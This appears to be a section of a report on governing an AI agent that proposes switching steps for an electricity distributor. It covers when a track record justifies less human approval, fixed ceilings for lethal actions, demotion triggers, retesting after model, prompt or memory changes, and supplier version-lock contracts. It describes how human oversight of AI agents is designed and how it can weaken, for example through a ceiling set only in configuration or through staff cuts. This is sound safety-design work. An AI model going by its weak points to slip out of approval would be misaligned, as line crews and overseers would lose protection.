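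T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* reports that even conventional restoration systems have no standardised performance tests, though the research institute EPRI is developing test cases. Until those are ready, someone outside the distributor should choose the test storms, because a company could easily choose mild ones.

### Whether a good record should be enough

People disagree about whether any track record could justify moving a dangerous action to a looser level. Malik lets performance data decide, as do Weber and Taneja, who also require human authorisation. In *Soei* (2026), coding agents gain each level when their test scores pass a set threshold. The best argument for this view is that when approval is always required, engineers who see hundreds of sound proposals stop reading them, while customers wait for power. If the agent is more reliable than the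 person checking it, the check may add delay and little safety.

Others cap an agent's autonomy according to the consequences of its actions. ASD's ACSC supports earned autonomy but requires human approval before high-impact actions, with no exception for a good record. Burugupalli and colleagues use a similar rule to decide how much validation a drug-development agent needs. Their formula can assign a score of 3, or "low" risk, to an agent that only retrieves information, even when its output affects direct patient care. A minimum risk class then raises the rating to "very high".

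*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers in which levels vary by situation, but safety-critical or irreversible actions always go to a person. The prototype enforces this ceiling only through a configuration setting, so anyone who can edit the setting can remove the ceiling. The distributor should enforce its own ceiling in the gateway.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the permitted level on how much accountability an organisation will accept, separately from what the agent can do. This gives a company a reason to restrict even a very capable agent. But it could also let a company willing to take large risks permit too much, even though line workers would suffer the injuries.

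Much of this dispute depends on how long a record would have to be. Suppose the distributor runs 300 switching sequences a year and would accept one fatal error in 100 years, or one in 30,000 sequences. To support a claim that the agent meets that rate, it would need about 90,000 sequences without a fatal error, which would take 300 years. A hundred such distributors could collect that many in three years, but only if their networks were alike and the agent stayed the same.

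The case for performance data is stronger if most wrong steps affect lines where nobody is working. If only 1 wrong sequence in 100 would affect a line where a crew is working, the distributor has to show that fewer than 1 sequence in 300 is wrong, which takes about 900 faultless sequences, or three years. However, the 1 in 100 is an estimate that doesn't come from the agent's record, and the true figure rises in storms, when crews are out on many lines.

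The case for a ceiling is stronger where an error can kill someone before anyone can react. Below the ceiling, the level should depend on performance data. The ceiling can move if engineers change the consequence of an error. For example, if a crew could fit a lock that physically prevented a switch from closing, a wrong command could no longer make that line live, and the distributor could rate the action again.

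### A trial for the steps that can move

Under this approach, closing a switch stays at the approval level. Opening one can cut off customers but doesn't put voltage on a line, so the distributor could make it a separate action class. This class would cover only switches that are built to interrupt the current, and only cases when fewer than 1,000 customers would lose supply and none of them is a hospital or on the medical register. An engineer could normally notice a mistake in this class and restore supply before it did serious harm.

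The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part of the procedure | Rule for moving these opening steps to supervision |
|---|---|
| Entry evidence | 300 consecutive sound proposals from the current version on ordinary days, and 59 from varied storms, live or simulated; engineers have passed their latest seeded-error test and a stop drill |
| Trial period | Six months including a winter, on a quarter of the network, with no staff cuts; approval still applies in storms |
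| Decision-maker | The head of network safety, who has no target for staff savings, signs the promotion and sends the evidence to the regulator |
| Immediate return to approval | A wrong step cuts off customers, a stop command fails, live switch positions disappear, the forecast warns of a storm, or the agent's version changes |
| Return after a pattern | Engineers stop or correct more than 2 of the latest 100 steps |
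| Moving up again | The company has fixed the cause, three months have passed, and the head of network safety signs again on new evidence |

The 59 storm proposals support only a claim that fewer than 5% are faulty, so storm proposals stay at the approval level. A longer storm record could later justify raising their level separately.

Demotion should be quicker than promotion, since an unnecessary demotion wastes some review time, while a late one can lead to an outage. Some demotions will happen by chance. If engineers have to correct 1% of an agent's steps on average, they will correct more than 2 steps in 100 about 8% of the time. At 100 steps a month, the agent would lose its level about once a year without having got any worse. The three-month wait keeps the agent from switching back and forth between levels, which would leave engineers unsure whether its next command needs their approval.

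The gateway should apply the storm rule when the forecast arrives, because a change mid-storm would suddenly put dozens of proposals in front of the engineers. Stepping down also takes work. When Waymo withdrew its service during the power cut, it had to tell its cars to pull over and then bring them back to depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

Control rooms already use software with switchable modes. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes a manual mode, in which staff carry out the switching sheet that the software generates, and an automatic mode, in which the software carries it out.

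### Changes that void the evidence

A record applies only to the agent, network and staff that produced it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* excludes evidence that has expired or no longer applies, but lets an agent keep any authority that valid evidence still supports. For example, a new template for outage notices need not affect the distributor's evidence about switching if the two jobs share no instructions.

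| Change | Why the old evidence may fail | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any decision may differ | Treat it as a first use: all scenarios, plus seeded errors, because the new model's faults may look different |
| New tool or permission | The agent can take actions that nobody has rated | List and rate the actions again, then run all scenarios |
| Changed prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A small edit can alter unrelated behaviour | A shorter set of scenarios, and all of them if any result changes |
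| New line or solar farm | A disconnected line may still be live from local generation | Replay faults in that part of the network |
| New screens or many new engineers | People may notice less | Seeded errors and a stop drill |

Some agents change without a new version number. In Weber and Taneja's design, the software retrieves people's past corrections to steer new outputs, so its behaviour can shift within hours while the model stays the same. The distributor's version record should therefore cover the agent's memory as well as its model, tools and prompt. For switching, freezing the memory between tests would be simplest.

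*Soei* demotes an agent automatically if a model upgrade worsens a measured result. For switching, the distributor should go further and require approval again as soon as the upgrade arrives, because an upgrade can introduce a fault that the routine measurements don't cover. The distributor should then promote the agent again once it passes.

### Suppliers who update models remotely

Many companies reach their agent's model over the internet, on the supplier's computers. The supplier can then change the model overnight, and the distributor may find out only when the agent behaves differently. ASD’s ACSC recommends approved lists of tool versions, a way to return to known-good behaviour, and cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected code. All of these need the supplier's cooperation if the supplier runs the model, so the distributor should put them in the contract:

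- **Version lock.** The supplier won't alter the model, its filters or its hidden instructions under the version name that the distributor tested.
- **Notice.** The supplier announces each change, with a description, at least 90 days ahead.
- **Overlap.** The distributor can test the new version while the old one still runs, and can return to the old one for a fixed period.
- **Emergency changes.** The supplier may fix a serious security flaw at once, but must tell the control room before the change takes effect.
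- **Subcontractors.** The same terms bind any company whose model or tools the supplier uses.

The notice period has to be longer than the retest. If the retest takes eight weeks and the contract gives 30 days' notice, the distributor will spend about a month with either an untested agent or none. After an emergency change, the agent can keep working at a stricter level that doesn't depend on the old evidence, such as one where it only gives advice. Delaying the fix to keep the test results valid would leave a known vulnerability in the system.

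A version lock can't last forever, because suppliers retire old models. A company that runs the model on its own computers decides when to replace it, but also has to secure and maintain it. A small distributor may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier. It could buy jointly with other distributors, or the regulator could make the terms a condition of using an agent for switching.

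The distributor should also check that the supplier keeps its promise, perhaps by running the same 50 simulated faults every night and investigating any sudden change in the results. Answers vary a little from night to night, so a small change might mean nothing. The test could also miss an update that changes only the answers to other faults.

### Pressure to promote, and the way back

Promoting an agent to a level with less human review can speed up power restoration. According to a vendor's account in Electric Energy Online, automatic restoration takes a few seconds, while manually validated restoration takes five minutes or more. Faster restoration benefits customers, as well as distributors whose regulators penalise long outages. Review is also expensive, so the manager who requests a promotion may have a budget that depends on the decision. Someone else should therefore sign it.

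The larger risk comes after the promotion. Suppose supervision works well for a year and the distributor cuts the night shift from two engineers to one. If an overnight fault then triggers a return to approval, the shift can't meet the level sheet's two-engineer condition, so switching drops to advice. The one engineer has to enter every command by hand, possibly with a storm on the way. Managers who foresee this will be tempted to loosen the trigger.

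Hiring doesn't solve the problem quickly, because new engineers need training and switching authorisation, and the experienced ones may have lost practice. The distributor should run its fallback drill with the smaller crew before it cuts any posts. It should keep enough authorised engineers available to handle its worst recorded storm at the stricter level. Any plan to go below that number should require the same evidence and signature as promoting the agent, since it removes the option of engineers taking the work back from the agent.
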